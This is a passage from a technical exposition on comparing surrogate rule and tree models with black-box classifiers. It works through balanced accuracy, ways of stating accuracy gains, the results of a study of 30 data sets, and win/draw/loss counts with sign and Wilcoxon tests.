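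In the running example, the surrogate predicts "positive" for 60 cases, of which 42 are positive. The definition gives 0.06 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.036, and the identity gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 0.036.

On one data set, $p$ is fixed, so the two measures rank rules in the same order. Across data sets they differ, because the highest possible WRAcc is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the classes are equal but only 0.0196 for the bankruptcy data. An average of WRAcc over many data sets therefore gives more weight to the balanced ones, much as an average of accuracy gains does.

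### Unequal costs

Balanced accuracy ignores how common each kind of error is. Suppose a model in the running example correctly classifies 80% of the positives and 85% of the negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5%, higher than the black box's 78.9%. Its raw accuracy is 84.5%, below the constant's 90%, because it misses 20 positives and wrongly labels 135 negatives as positive.

Whether that is a good model depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed positive is as bad as $k$ false alarms, the model's errors are equivalent to $20k + 135$ false alarms. The black box misses 40 positives and raises 20 false alarms, which is equivalent to $40k + 20$. The model is better than the black box if $k$ is above 5.75, and better than the constant, which misses all 100 positives, if $k$ is above about 1.7.

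Raw accuracy implies that $k$ is 1. Balanced accuracy implies that $k$ is the number of negatives per positive, which is 9 here and would be 99 if 1% of the cases were positive. But a disease does not become more harmful to miss because it is rarer. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) criticizes common corrections for imbalance, including those that add or remove training cases, for assuming a link between rarity and harm that may not exist.

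A researcher who can estimate $k$ can use a weighted average instead:

$$w \times \text{true positive rate} + (1-w) \times \text{true negative rate}, \qquad w = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

With $k = 1$ this is raw accuracy, and with $k = 9$ in the example it is balanced accuracy. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* recommends the related adjustment of evaluating the classifier at whatever class mix is relevant to the decision.

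The objection matters less for a surrogate used only for explanation, since nobody uses it to decide how to treat patients. Equal weights are then a reasonable default if the reader is equally interested in what leads to each prediction.

### Few cases in the rare class

The 55.0% fidelity on positives comes from only 80 cases, so its 95% margin is about ±11 points. Averaging it with the much more precise figure for negatives roughly halves the margin, giving a balanced fidelity of 76.6% ± 5.5 points, compared with a margin of ±1.4 points for raw fidelity. Two surrogates whose balanced fidelities differ by a few points may therefore be equally good.

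For fidelity, running both models on 12,500 unlabelled patients would give about 1,000 positive predictions and reduce the margin of error on the 55.0% to about 3 points. For balanced accuracy, a researcher who can't get more true labels should at least report an interval. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a Bayesian method that estimates a probability distribution for the accuracy in each class and combines the distributions, so the average reflects the uncertainty about a small class.

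### Models trained for raw accuracy

Balanced measures can also be unfair to a model trained for a different objective. A classifier maximises raw accuracy by predicting "positive" when the probability of that class is above 50%, but it maximises balanced accuracy by doing so when the probability is above $p$, the overall share of positives. This is because a case with probability $s$ of being positive contributes to balanced accuracy in proportion to $s/p$ if the model calls it positive and $(1-s)/(1-p)$ if the model calls it negative, and $s/p$ is larger whenever $s$ exceeds $p$. In the running example, the best threshold for balanced accuracy is therefore 10%.

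This is also the best rule for a version of the problem with equally common classes. *Towards Competitive Classifiers for Unbalanced Classification Problems* (2016) proves that the rule's accuracy on that version equals its average class rate on the original problem, whatever the imbalance. A low balanced accuracy may thus mean only that the threshold was set for another purpose. One way to correct this is to move the threshold after training, as *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) does. When Arzamasov and colleagues were interested in balanced accuracy, they instead gave the rarer class more weight in training both the black box and the white box.

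If the purpose is to explain an existing black box, only the surrogate's training should change, since reweighting the black box would produce a different model to explain. But reweighting the surrogate can make it agree with the black box on fewer cases. Suppose the black box calls 80 of 1,000 test cases positive, and one leaf of the surrogate tree holds 15 of those positives and 35 negatives. Ordinary training labels the leaf "negative", which disagrees with the black box on 15 cases. Training with equal total weight for each class would label it "positive", because 15 of 80 positives is a much larger share than 35 of 920 negatives, and the surrogate would then disagree on 35 cases.

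| Measure | Leaf labelled "negative" | Leaf labelled "positive" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw fidelity | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Balanced fidelity | 76.6% | 84.1% |
| F1 score | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The new label raises balanced fidelity by 7.5 points and lowers the other four scores. It also makes the rule wrong about the black box's prediction for 35 of the 50 patients it covers. Showing the percentage of the leaf's patients that the black box flags would avoid the need to choose a label. That percentage is 30%, compared with 8% for all patients.

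## Accuracy gains

If the goal is a readable model that makes predictions, a black box is worth training only if its surrogate predicts better than a directly trained white box. In the running example, the directly trained white box is correct on 914 of the 1,000 cases and the surrogate on 924. Researchers describe such improvements in at least five ways, which give figures from 1.0 to 71 for this gain of ten cases.

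### Five statements of one improvement

Let $a_d$ be the accuracy of the directly trained white box (91.4%), $a_s$ that of the surrogate (92.4%), $a_h$ that of the black box (94.0%) and $a_0$ that of the majority-class predictor (90.0%). The last column of the table applies the same formulas to an invented data set with two equally common classes. Its four accuracies, in the same order, are 80%, 81%, 85% and 50%.

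| Statement | Formula | Running example | Equal classes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Percentage points | $a_s - a_d$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Relative increase in accuracy | $(a_s - a_d)/a_d$ | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Reduction in errors | $(a_s - a_d)/(1 - a_d)$ | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| Increase in the gain over the majority class | $(a_s - a_d)/(a_d - a_0)$ | 71% | 3.3% |
| Share of the gap closed | $(a_s - a_d)/(a_h - a_d)$ | 38% | 20% |

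The formulas all have the same numerator, which is ten cases in the running example. They divide it by 914 correct predictions, 86 errors, the 14 cases by which the white box beats the constant, or the 26 cases by which the black box beats the white box.

The gain in percentage points is the most practical measure because it shows how many more cases the surrogate will get right. With a gain of one point, a hospital that classifies 20,000 patients a year could expect 200 more correct predictions. The relative increase in accuracy adds little, because its denominator, the baseline accuracy, is close to 1 for any reasonably accurate model. It is useful mainly where each correct prediction produces something of value, such as a parcel sent to the right depot.

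If all mistakes are equally harmful, the reduction in errors measures the share of harm from mistakes that the surrogate avoids. The same gain in accuracy counts for more near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors, while going from 60% to 61% removes only one in 40.

The increase in the gain over the majority class compares how much the two readable models have learned beyond the class frequencies. It is the least stable of the five measures when classes are imbalanced. If the directly trained white box had been correct on 904 cases and the surrogate on 914, the same ten-case difference would be an increase of 250%. If the directly trained white box had only matched the accuracy of always predicting the majority class, the formula would divide by zero.

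The share of the gap closed measures how much of the black box's advantage the white-box model keeps, so it is the measure most specific to surrogates. It can be negative, as on Eshbaugh's medical insurance data, where the $R^2$ values give a share of −122%. The share also doesn't show how large the gap is. Closing all of a 0.1-point gap has no practical use, while closing a fifth of a 20-point gap might be useful.

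Sampling error affects all five figures, but a small denominator makes it look much larger. Suppose that, of the 1,000 cases, the surrogate alone is right on 30 and the directly trained white box alone is right on 20. The surrogate is then 1 point more accurate, with a 95% margin of about 1.4 points either way, so the true improvement could lie between −0.4 and +2.4 points. As a share of the 2.6-point gap, that is a range from −15% to 92%, even if the gap is known exactly.

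A weak comparison model also inflates the measured gain. If better settings raised the directly trained white box from 91.4% to 92.0%, the surrogate's advantage would fall to 0.4 points, the reduction in errors from 11.6% to 5.0%, and the share of the gap closed from 38% to 20%.

### The study of 30 data sets

Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021) designed their study of 30 data sets, *Pedagogical Rule Extraction for Learning Interpretable Models*, with this problem in mind. Of the 21 earlier methods they reviewed, only one had been compared with a tuned white box, in a paper that Arzamasov co-wrote. Many of the earlier papers used fewer than seven data sets.

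The 30 data sets come from public collections and cover subjects such as bicycle rentals, wine quality and pulsar signals. Each has two classes, between 4,885 and 98,049 cases, and between 4 and 178 numerical features. Arzamasov and colleagues trained on only 100 or 400 cases to test whether a black box helps when data are scarce, which left thousands of cases for testing. They repeated each experiment with 25 different splits, chosen so that the training sets overlapped as little as possible.

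For each split they trained a random forest and a set of boosted trees (many small trees built in sequence, each correcting the ones before it). They then built surrogates of each black box with a range of generators, and compared them with white boxes of the same kind trained only on the real cases. The decision trees came in three forms:

- trees with at most eight leaves;
- trees whose maximum number of leaves, from 2 to 128, was tuned by cross-validation, with the surrogate allowed no more leaves than the directly trained tree;
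- trees with almost no limit on their size.

They also tested two standard algorithms for learning rule lists, IREP and RIPPER, with at most eight rules, and two algorithms that look for a single good rule.

#### Which generators helped

Almost every generator improved the accuracy of trees with no real size limit. With 400 training cases and trees that were limited or tuned, six of the generators tended to give lower accuracy than direct training. Arzamasov and colleagues explain that an unlimited tree overfits a small training set, so it is easier to beat than a limited or tuned one. They add that some generators help only if the surrogate can grow large.

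Three of the six unsuccessful generators draw each feature separately, one of them much as TREPAN did. Another places its cases near the boundary where the black box's prediction changes. The four generators that consistently helped all stay close to the real cases, so they roughly preserve the correlations between features:

- KDE, or kernel density estimation, puts a small bell-shaped cloud around each training case and samples from the clouds.
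- KDEB draws cases evenly from a ball around each training case.
- SMOTE places new cases between a training case and one of its five nearest neighbours.
- MUNGE changes about half of a training case's features by random amounts that depend on the distance to its nearest neighbour.

These four generators improved the accuracy and fidelity of the limited and tuned trees, with almost no change in the number of leaves. A generator's popularity was a poor guide to its value, since only KDEB had already appeared in the literature on this kind of rule extraction, and nobody had tested whether it made trees more accurate.

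#### Mean gains

On average across all data sets and splits, random forests beat the majority-class predictor by 12.6 percentage points with 100 training cases and 14.7 points with 400. Boosted trees beat it by 13.8 and 15.4 points, respectively.

The next table gives the mean fidelity of the rule lists to the boosted trees, again in points above the majority-class predictor. The rule lists in the top row were trained without the black box's predictions.

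| Extra training cases | IREP, 100 cases | RIPPER, 100 cases | IREP, 400 cases | RIPPER, 400 cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (direct training) | 6.4 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Training cases repeated with black-box labels | 5.8 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Uniform generator | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| KDE, each feature separately | 10.2 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| SMOTE | 10.7 | 8.9 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| KDE | 12.1 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
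| Unlabelled real cases | 14.0 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.2 |

With 100 training cases, KDE almost doubled IREP's fidelity gain and more than doubled RIPPER's. With 400 cases, KDE added only 1.9 points for IREP and 3.1 for RIPPER, since the directly trained lists were already better.

With 400 training cases, IREP's rules surprisingly had a smaller fidelity gain after learning from thousands of uniformly generated cases labelled by the black box (5.5 points) than after learning from the true labels alone (9.8 points). A uniform generator puts most of its cases where real ones never occur, and if some of the list's eight rules cover those regions, fewer are left for the rest.

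Adding the black box's labels for the existing training cases made little difference, and for IREP it slightly reduced fidelity. This supports the explanation that surrogates benefit mainly from more training cases. Real cases without true labels helped even more. They also tended to produce more accurate trees than KDE-generated cases did, even though there were at most 10,000 of them, while KDE brought the trees' training sets to 100,000. A hospital with plenty of undiagnosed patients on file should therefore have the black box label those before generating artificial ones.

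The pattern was similar for single rules, which Arzamasov and colleagues scored by weighted relative accuracy. With boosted trees as the black box and 100 training cases, KDE raised the mean score from 7.0% to 8.0% for one of the two algorithms and from 7.5% to 7.9% for the other. With 400 cases, the scores rose from 8.6% to 9.1% and from 8.9% to 9.1%.

#### The share of the gap closed

Arzamasov and colleagues report in their April 2022 revision that surrogate decision trees built with KDE close 20–60% of the accuracy gap between directly trained trees and the black box. The 2021 version gave a range of 17–41%.

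New experiments do not seem to explain the change. For the tuned trees, the surrogate has the same numbers of wins, draws and losses in both versions, for both black boxes and both training sizes. The random forests' mean gain with 400 training cases fell from 14.7 to 14.5 points, which narrows the gap and so raises the share. But if the directly trained trees were four points behind the forests, this would raise a share of 41% only to 43%.

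The formula may have changed, since "closer" is ambiguous. Dividing the improvement by the remaining gap instead of the original one would turn 17–41% into 20–69%, which matches the new range only at its lower end. The revision may also cover a different selection of trees and training sizes. It gives no formula for the range, so the safest reading is that KDE closed between a fifth and a little over half of the gap. If that gap averaged five points, the improvement would be between one and three points.

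### Domingos's 60%

A much older result falls at the top of this range. *Knowledge Acquisition from Examples via Multiple Models* (Domingos, 1997) introduced CMM, a method that turns an ensemble of rule sets into a single rule set. The ensemble comes from bagging, which trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the data and combines the resulting models' predictions by vote. CMM then uses the same algorithm to train a surrogate of the ensemble on the original cases plus artificial ones.

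Domingos (1998) reports that, across 26 data sets, CMM kept an average of 60% of bagging's accuracy gain over a single run of C4.5RULES. The same algorithm produced the members of the bagged ensemble. This measure is the same as the share of the gap closed, with bagging as the black box and the single run as the directly trained white box.

CMM's rule sets, however, were typically two to six times as complex as those from the single run, and Domingos found that changing the number of artificial cases traded accuracy against complexity. Arzamasov and colleagues kept their surrogate trees to the same size limits as the directly trained ones. When they tried a version of CMM's generator, with a random forest in place of Domingos's ensemble, it was one of the six generators that tended to make limited and tuned trees less accurate with 400 training cases. The data sets and algorithms also differed,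 so size may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, a 60% share is weaker evidence for surrogates when it takes several times as many rules than it would be at equal size.

### Averaging shares over data sets

An average share such as Domingos's can mean two different things. Let $g_j$ be the number of points by which the surrogate beats the directly trained white box on data set $j$, and let $G_j$ be the black box's lead over that white box. For $D$ data sets,

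$$\text{mean share} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{g_j}{G_j}, \qquad \text{pooled share} = \frac{\sum_j g_j}{\sum_j G_j}$$

Suppose a method closes 5 points of a 10-point accuracy gap to the black box on one data set and loses 0.5 points on another, where the gap is 0.5 points. The shares are 50% and −100%, so the mean share is −25%. The pooled share is 4.5/10.5, or 43%. The method therefore appears to do more harm than good if we average the shares, but to close nearly half of the gap if we pool them.

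The pooled share is a weighted average of the individual shares, with each data set's gap as its weight, so the first data set here counts 20 times as much as the second. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to recover as many correct predictions as possible, and it stops a tiny gap from dominating the result. On a test set of 1,000 cases, a gap of 0.5 points is five cases, so the −100% might easily have been +100% with a different sample.

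But when data sets are pooled, one with a large gap can also dominate. The following shares are calculated from the accuracies that Craven and Shavlik reported for TREPAN, with C4.5 as the directly trained tree.

| Data set | Network's lead over C4.5 (points) | TREPAN's lead over C4.5 (points) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart disease | 13.5 | 10.8 | 80% |
| Promoters | 6.2 | 3.2 | 52% |
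| Protein coding | 3.8 | 1.1 | 29% |
| Voting | 3.0 | 1.6 | 53% |
| **Mean share** | | | **53%** |
| **Pooled share** | **26.5** | **16.7** | **63%** |

The pooled share is ten points higher because the heart disease data set, the smallest of the four, accounts for half of the total gap. The protein-coding data set is by far the largest and has the most precise accuracies and the lowest share, but it accounts for only a seventh of the total gap.

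Arzamasov and colleagues suggest comparing the mean gains of the black boxes with those of the trees, so their 20–60% is probably a range of pooled shares. Domingos's 60% could be either kind.

The median offers some protection against extreme shares. If a method's shares on five data sets were 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and −100%, the mean would be 19% and the median 45%. The median would still be 45% if the worst share were −1,000%. This is useful if that share comes from a tiny gap, but it can hide a real failure. With only two data sets, the median is the average of the two shares and therefore the same as the mean.

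### Percentage changes in the model-copying experiments

Averages of error reductions have the same weakness, as the 2026 experiments of Jiménez and Pujol show. For each combination of data set and black box, they calculated

$$100 \times \frac{m_c - m_b}{m_b}$$

where $m_c$ is the error rate of the smoothed copy and $m_b$ that of the ordinary copy, trained only on the black box's labels. With six data sets and three black boxes, each type of copy had 18 combinations. The mean changes under standard smoothing look quite different next to the medians and extremes.

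| Copy | Mean change in errors | Median | Largest reduction | Largest increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small network | −7.5% | −3.0% | −67.8% | +8.3% |
| Medium network | −7.0% | −3.2% | −55.6% | +20.0% |
| Large network | −16.6% | −5.3% | −100.0% | +8.6% |
| Boosted trees | +0.9% | +0.4% | −33.3% | +23.1% |

For all three networks the mean reduction is more than twice the median, so a few large reductions must account for much of the mean. The −100% for the large network almost certainly comes from an artificial data set of two interlocking spirals with a neural network as the black box. In the detailed results, this is the only combination on which copies reach an accuracy of 100.0%. The ordinary copy's accuracy also rounds to 100.0%, so it makes on average at most about one mistake on the 2,000 test cases. Removing that mistake counts as a 100% reduction. Without this result, the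 mean for the large network would be about −11.7%.

The detailed accuracies for the medium network, from an experiment with the same amount of smoothing, include several more examples.

| Data set | Black box | Ordinary copy's errors | Smoothed copy's errors | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spirals | Boosted trees | 0.4% | 0.2% | −0.2 | −50% |
| Spirals | Random forest | 1.1% | 0.7% | −0.4 | −36% |
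| Irregular blobs | Boosted trees | 12.0% | 11.0% | −1.0 | −8% |
| Sonar readings | Neural network | 11.4% | 13.8% | +2.4 | +21% |

The one-point change on the irregular blobs removes far more mistakes than either change on the spirals, but its percentage is much smaller. The increase on the sonar data is one more mistake in a test set of 42.

Both copies of the neural network make no errors on the spirals, to the precision given, so the percentage change for that combination is undefined. The other 17 have a mean change of −5.4%. Nearly all of this comes from the two spiral results in the table, and the remaining 15 average −0.3%. Dividing the total change in error rate by the ordinary copies' total error rate gives a reduction of only 1.9%, or about 0.15 percentage points per combination. Smoothing probably helps the medium network a little, since most of the changes are reductions, but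 a reader who saw only the mean would expect a larger effect.

Changes in fidelity can be just as hard to interpret. When boosted trees copied the random forest, smoothing increased disagreements by 86% on one artificial data set and by 95% on another. Fidelity fell from 99.86% to 99.74% on the first data set and from 97.2% to 94.6% on the second, a drop more than 20 times as large.

#### Geometric means

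The arithmetic mean also treats reductions and increases unequally. If method A makes half as many errors as method B on one data set and twice as many on another, the changes are −50% and +100%, and their mean is +25%. Swapping the methods gives the same two changes in the opposite order, so each method appears to make 25% more errors than the other.

A geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It multiplies the ratios of new to old errors and takes the root that matches their number:

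$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{D}\frac{e_j^{\text{new}}}{e_j^{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/D}$$

The geometric mean of the ratios 0.5 and 2 is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1$, or no change on average. It suits questions about proportional change, where halving and doubling should cancel out.

It does not solve the problem of small error rates. The medium network's 17 combinations give these four summaries:

| Summary | Change in errors |
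|---|---:|
| Pooled | −1.9% |
| Median | −3.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | −5.4% |
| Geometric mean | −7.1% |

The geometric mean gives the largest reduction because it puts more weight on the halving on the spirals than the arithmetic mean does. It can never exceed the arithmetic mean of the same ratios, so the average reduction it gives is always at least as large. A single ratio of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the large network's one reduction of 100% would produce an average reduction of 100%.

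Shares of the gap closed can be negative, so a geometric mean cannot be used. The pooled share is the better summary for readers interested in the total number of correct predictions, and the median is better for those who want to know what to expect on a typical data set. In both cases, readers also need the four accuracies for each data set to see whether a striking share reflects a difference of ten points or half a point.

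## Win/draw/loss counts

An average gain can come from a small improvement on most data sets or a large one on a few. Researchers therefore often add a win/draw/loss count, the number of experiments in which one method scores better than, the same as, or worse than another. In the running example, the surrogate is correct on 924 cases and the directly trained white box on 914, so the experiment counts as one win for the surrogate. The count ignores the size of the difference, so the surrogate would also get one win if it were correct on 915 cases or on all 1,000.

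A win/draw/loss count ignores the size of each difference, so no single data set can dominate it. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) compares naïve Bayes with AODE, a more elaborate version, on 54 data sets. AODE is 1.9 points more accurate on average, but three data sets account for over a third of the total difference, and the median difference is only 0.7 points. The count is 44/2/8 in AODE's favour, so its advantage is widespread though usually small.

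Counting wins, draws and losses also doesn't require gains on different datasets to share a common scale. Averaging gains was a problem because it treats one point of accuracy on data with 2% positives as worth the same as one point on evenly split data.

### The counts for the 30 data sets

Arzamasov and colleagues report counts because a mean can combine experiments with very different results. The table compares surrogate trees built with KDE, one of their successful generators, with directly trained trees. Each set of counts lists the surrogate's wins first.

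| Black box | Training cases | At most eight leaves | Tuned size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees | 100 | 570/17/161 | 464/104/180 |
| Boosted trees | 400 | 527/4/219 | 460/90/200 |
| Random forest | 100 | 578/6/164 | 483/78/187 |
| Random forest | 400 | 540/1/209 | 479/64/207 |

With 25 splits of each of 30 data sets, each set of wins, draws and losses should add up to 750. The counts for 100 training cases add up to 748, so two experiments are missing.

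In the top row, the size-limited surrogate is more accurate than the directly trained tree in 76% of experiments and less accurate in 22%. Someone with a similar data set would therefore have about a one in five chance of getting a worse tree by using the black box, a risk that a mean gain doesn't show.

When the trees are tuned, the surrogate wins 106 fewer experiments, draws 87 more and loses 19 more, so tuning mostly turns wins into draws.

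For single rules, a larger mean gain can come with fewer wins. With boosted trees as the black box, KDE raised one algorithm's mean weighted relative accuracy by 0.4 points with 100 training cases and by 0.2 points with 400, but the win/draw/loss counts were 482/34/232 with 100 cases and 504/34/212 with 400. This can happen if rules learned from 400 cases vary less from split to split, because a small advantage then shows up more consistently.

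Arzamasov and colleagues call the improvement with 400 cases "even more significant" than the one with 100, but the counts only weakly support this. The share of wins rises from 64% to 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance even if all the experiments were independent.

### Draws and near-draws

Two models draw if they are correct on the same number of test cases, even if the cases differ. Draws are common when the test set is small. If two models disagree on four cases and each is equally likely to be right about any of them, they draw 38% of the time, compared with less than 4% if they disagree on 500 cases.

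In the study of 30 data sets, 14% of the experiments with tuned trees in the top row were draws. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, because the test sets contained thousands of cases. A more likely cause is the rule that a tuned surrogate may not have more leaves than the directly trained tree. Tuning sometimes limits a tree to two leaves, and if both predict the majority class, the tree predicts that class for every case. A surrogate with the same limit may well do the same, especially when positives are rare, and the experiment is then a draw.

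If only exact ties count as draws, draws are rare, and a lead of one test case usually counts as a win. Benavoli and colleagues instead treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. The mean differences they list for AODE and naïve Bayes give very different counts under the two rules.

| Differences that count as wins | AODE wins | Draws | Naïve Bayes wins |
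|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any difference | 44 | 2 | 8 |
| More than 1 point | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| More than 3 points | 13 | 40 | 1 |
| Statistically significant differences | 19 | 35 | 0 |

With a tolerance of one point, half of the comparisons are draws. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that no tolerance is uniquely correct and that the analyst has to choose one from experience. One point would be too large for the bankruptcy data, where it is half of the largest possible gain over the majority-class predictor.

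The last row of the table counts only differences that pass a significance test on their own data set, which is a common practice. Demšar argues that this makes a comparison less reliable. Suppose method A beats method B on each of 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin. The count would be 0/1,000/0, although A is very unlikely to have won every time by luck.

Significance is also a poor guide to the size of a difference. AODE's lead of 0.2 points on a hepatitis data set is significant, but its lead of 5.6 points on a squash data set is not, because results on the squash data vary much more from split to split.

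### The sign test

The sign test estimates how easily a count could arise by chance. If two methods are equally good, each should win about half of the decided comparisons, like heads and tails in coin tosses. For $w$ wins in $n$ independent comparisons, with $w$ more than half of $n$, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=w}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

This is the probability of a result at least as lopsided, in either direction, if the methods are equally good. For larger counts, it is easier to calculate how many standard deviations the wins lie from an even split:

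$$z = \frac{w - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

A value above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

The test reaches that level only with many comparisons or a lopsided result. A method must win on at least 9 of 10 data sets, 15 of 20, or 21 of 30.

Demšar recommends dividing draws equally between the methods, because a draw is evidence that they are equally good. His example compares two versions of the tree learner C4.5 by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. One version sets the minimum number of cases per leaf to zero, and the other tunes it. On 14 data sets, the tuned version has 10 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

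Splitting the two draws evenly between wins and losses gives 11 wins in 14. Demšar calls this significant at the 5% level, using a table of critical values that match the normal approximation, but the exact formula gives a p-value of 0.057. Leaving out the draws gives 10 wins in 12 and a p-value of 0.039. With so few data sets, the treatment of two draws determines whether the exact p-value is below 0.05.

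### Splits of the same data set

The size-limited surrogate in the top row of the earlier table has 570 wins and 161 losses, or 731 decided experiments. If these were all independent, the wins would lie

$$\frac{570 - 365.5}{\sqrt{731}/2} = 15.1$$

standard deviations from an even split, which would rule out chance completely. But the experiments come from only 30 data sets, and splits of the same data set share most of their test cases. The smallest data set has 4,885 cases. With 100 of them used for training, the other 4,785 form the test set, and any two such test sets have at least 97.9% of their cases in common. If a surrogate does well on one split, it will probably do well on the others.

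The published total of 570 wins can arise in very different ways. The surrogate could have won 19 of the 25 splits on every data set, which would make it the better method on all 30. It could also have won nearly every split on 18 data sets and lost 13 to 12 on each of the other 12. A sign test on data sets rather than splits gives a p-value of about 2 in a billion in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

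Demšar therefore treats the data set as the unit. The splits serve only to estimate each method's score on a data set precisely, and each data set contributes one win, draw or loss. For example, if the surrogate had the higher mean accuracy on 23 of the 30 data sets, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.005, which is still good evidence but far weaker than 15 standard deviations.

Even different data sets may not be fully independent. The 54 that Benavoli and colleagues used include three versions of an artificial problem called "monks", three on solar flares and two on squash. AODE won on all eight, but these wins are probably weaker evidence than eight wins on independent data sets.

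#### Correcting the test for a single data set

Deciding which method is better on one particular data set requires more care with splits. In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio study this problem for the t-test, which compares the mean difference between two methods with its estimated error. They repeatedly drew 300 cases from a letter-recognition data set of 20,000 and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training case. The ordinary t-test on overlapping splits found nonexistent differences far more often than the intended 10% of the time.

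The ordinary test estimates the variance of the mean difference as $s^2/J$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the differences over $J$ splits. With $n_1$ training cases and $n_2$ test cases in each split, Nadeau and Bengio replace this with

$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2$$

Extra splits reduce the first term but not the second, so repeating the experiment on the same cases can't make the result arbitrarily certain. In ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, $J$ is 100 and $n_2/n_1$ is 1/9, so the corrected variance is 12 times the ordinary one and the margin of error is about 3.5 times as wide.

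The correction would not work well for Arzamasov and colleagues' experiments. It assumes, as an approximation, that a model's errors depend on the number of training cases but not on which cases they are. That is unrealistic with 100 training cases, where a different sample can produce a very different tree. Because the test sets are at least 47 times as large as the training sets, the correction would probably greatly exaggerate the uncertainty.

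### Using the size of the differences

The sign test ignores the size of each win or loss, which matters when a method wins by a lot and loses by a little. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead.

1. Calculate the difference between the two methods on each data set.
2. Rank the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the wins and, separately, the ranks of the losses, dividing the ranks of any draws between the two sums.
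4. Compare the smaller sum with the value expected by chance.

In Demšar's example with C4.5, the tuned version loses twice, by only 0.008 and 0.005, while several of its wins are by more than 0.02. In the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the ranks add up to 93 for the wins and 12 for the losses. The difference is significant at the 5% level because the smaller sum is below the critical value of 21. The normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is clearer evidence than the sign test gives on the same 14 results.

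The Wilcoxon test can find a significant difference that is too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues compared J48, a version of C4.5, with a variant that adds branches to the finished tree. The difference over 54 data sets was significant, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000, but their analysis of individual data sets classed the two methods as practically equivalent on 42 of them. They argue that two different classifiers never have exactly equal accuracy, so with enough data a test of exact equality will always find a difference.

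They instead estimate the probabilities of a practical win, draw and loss, counting differences within one point as draws. The simplest version uses only the number of each outcome. AODE has 24 wins, 27 draws and 3 losses, which gives a probability of about 69% that draws are the most common outcome. The signed-rank version averages the differences for every pair of data sets and classes each average as a win, draw or loss. A lead of 10 points on one data set and none on another therefore counts as a lead of 5. This version gives a 90% probability that wins for AODE are the most common outcome. The results differ because only the signed-rank version gives AODE's large wins more weight than its small ones.

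Both versions use one mean difference per data set, so they ignore how precise each estimate is. In *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, Corani and Benavoli (2015) first analyse each data set, allowing for overlapping splits, and then merge the resulting probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues' hierarchical model does both steps at once and gives each data set its own margin of error.

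### Large losses, weak rivals and circular results

Suppose a surrogate beats a directly trained tree on nine data sets, by 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 points, and loses on a tenth by 20 points. The count is 9/0/1, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.02 in the surrogate's favour, but the mean difference is −1.55 points. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.08. This p-value would be the same if the loss were only one point, because the loss would still have the highest rank.

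The best summary depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know whether the method usually helps can reasonably rely on the count, but a hospital whose data resemble the tenth data set should avoid the surrogate. If the same method serves all ten tasks, the total number of correct predictions may matter most. The mean shows that the surrogate reduces this total when the tasks are equally large.

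A count is also very sensitive to the quality of the comparison model. Suppose that on each of 30 data sets, a surrogate has an accuracy of 81.0%, an untuned white box 80.5% and a tuned one 81.5%. The surrogate's count is 30/0/0 against the untuned model and 0/0/30 against the tuned one. Its mean gain changes only from +0.5 to −0.5 points, which better reflects how close the three models are in accuracy.

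*Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015) may be a real example. It reports that a surrogate method was significantly more accurate than traditional rule learners in a study of 25 data sets. Arzamasov and colleagues list it among the papers without a tuned baseline, and a generator based on the same idea was one of the six that did badly in their experiments with limited and tuned trees. Their data sets and training sizes differed from those in the 2015 study, so the weak baseline may explain only part of the difference in results.

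With three or more methods, pairwise counts may not produce a ranking at all. Here are the accuracies of three invented surrogates.

| Data set | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| **Mean** | **80.7%** | **81.3%** | **81.7%** |

A beats B on two of the three data sets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A paper that compared only A with B would recommend A, and one that compared only C with A would recommend C. The average ranks are tied, because each surrogate comes first, second and third once. The means rank C first, B second and A last, but A is last mainly because of its poor result on the second data set. It beats B by one and two points and loses to it by five.

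### Win rates on leaderboards

Recent benchmarks compare dozens of models, so they often replace pairwise counts with a win rate, the share of a model's comparisons with all the others that it wins. *HUMAINE*, a language model leaderboard hosted on Hugging Face, gives one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With 27 models, the highest possible score is 26.

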